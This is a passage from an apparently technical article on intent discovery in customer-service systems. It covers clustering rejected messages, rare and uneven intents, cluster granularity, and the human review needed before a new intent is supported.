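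### Which messages reach the clusters

Benchmarks use a clean collection of requests, but a live system can group only the requests its detector rejected. This excludes out-of-scope requests that the detector wrongly accepted, most of which are close to existing services. When out-of-scope requests are rare, most of the rejected messages may actually be supported requests. The largest clusters would then probably be familiar intents in unfamiliar wording. If a cluster contains slang for "check my balance", for example, developers need to add training examples rather than build a new feature.

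Mou and colleagues tested what happens when the unlabeled data includes requests for known intents. All the methods got worse on both known and new intents. DeepAligned and the end-to-end method declined more on known intents, because they had learned to give some of those requests a new label. Adding CLINC150's miscellaneous out-of-scope queries, which don't form a group, also lowered accuracy on new intents.

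Developers can avoid relying on the detector by clustering all recent messages, as the semi-supervised methods do. The program then has to find the new intents among a much larger number of ordinary requests.

### Rare requests

A need that few customers mention may never form its own cluster. Suppose a bank has 2,000 rejected messages and applies DeepAligned's rule with *K*′ = 40. A cluster must then contain at least 50 messages to count. If 12 people reported that an account holder had died, their messages would probably end up in a larger cluster about closing accounts, although the bank may have good reason to handle them separately.

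CLINC150 can't show how uneven intent sizes affect accuracy, because every intent has the same number of queries. If the language model had chosen every companion correctly, SPILL with the E5 encoder would have reached 94.3% accuracy on CLINC150 but only 45.4% on MTOP, whose intents are very uneven in size. K-means tends to divide large groups and merge small ones, which may explain much of this gap, as well as RAILS's high score on MTOP. Mou and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the sizes of the new intents became more unequal. Their end-to-end method lost more accuracy than the pipeline because it assumes that clusters are equally common.

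Some algorithms leave out isolated messages instead of forcing them into a cluster. Zendesk used one of these, HDBSCAN, before RAILS. In a test at production volume, HDBSCAN discarded roughly a third of the tickets. RAILS kept at least 93%.

### How finely to divide them

Wang and Zhou write that "nothing in the data selects a criterion" for grouping requests. In MASSIVE, each utterance has both an intent label and a broader scenario label, and a grouping that scores well on one set of labels can score badly on the other. In a running system, a practical test is whether the same procedure could serve every request in a group. Requests to send euros and dollars abroad can share an intent if the bank handles both through one form, but not if dollars require a separate application.

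Developers can state such a rule in a language model's prompt, but the rule can still be interpreted in different ways. Zendesk compared RAILS with a reference grouping that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made from a different prompt. Across four companies' tickets, the ARI was between 0.14 and 0.44, and HDBSCAN agreed with the reference even less. RAILS ran on a cheaper model in this test, so weaker judgments may explain part of the disagreement between RAILS and the reference.

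### From a cluster to a supported intent

A cluster shows that customers want something, but a person has to decide whether to provide it. To offer foreign transfers, for example, a bank needs a payment network, fraud checks and someone responsible for complaints, as well as a new intent label. If the bank decides against offering them, it can still use the cluster's messages to train an intent for these requests and reply that the service isn't available.

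The number of candidates can make this decision difficult. For each company, RAILS produced an average of 959 topics from about 110,000 tickets. A team that reviews only the largest topics will miss the rare needs again, so searching the small topics for words such as "fraud" or "died" also makes sense.

Names help reviewers, but a name can fit most of the messages in a cluster without fitting all of them. *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* describes a system that shows the model typical examples from a cluster and from its nearest neighbor, so that the name reflects the difference between them. Two clusters are then less likely to both get a name like "payment questions". But typical examples are the least likely to reveal a mistake, so a reviewer should also read some messages from the edge of the cluster.

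Developers should correct the cluster before training on it. Cluster A in the first table contains 42 messages, of which eight concern joint accounts or disputes. A classifier trained on all 42 would learn to send some of those customers to the foreign-transfer procedure. The new intent is also close to "transfer money", so developers need to retest the old intents and reset the rejection threshold.

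The search for new intents has to continue after one goes live, but each run of k-means or HDBSCAN produces clusters that aren't linked to those from the previous run. RAILS starts each week with the previous week's labels, so a recurring topic keeps its name and developers can see whether demand for it is growing.
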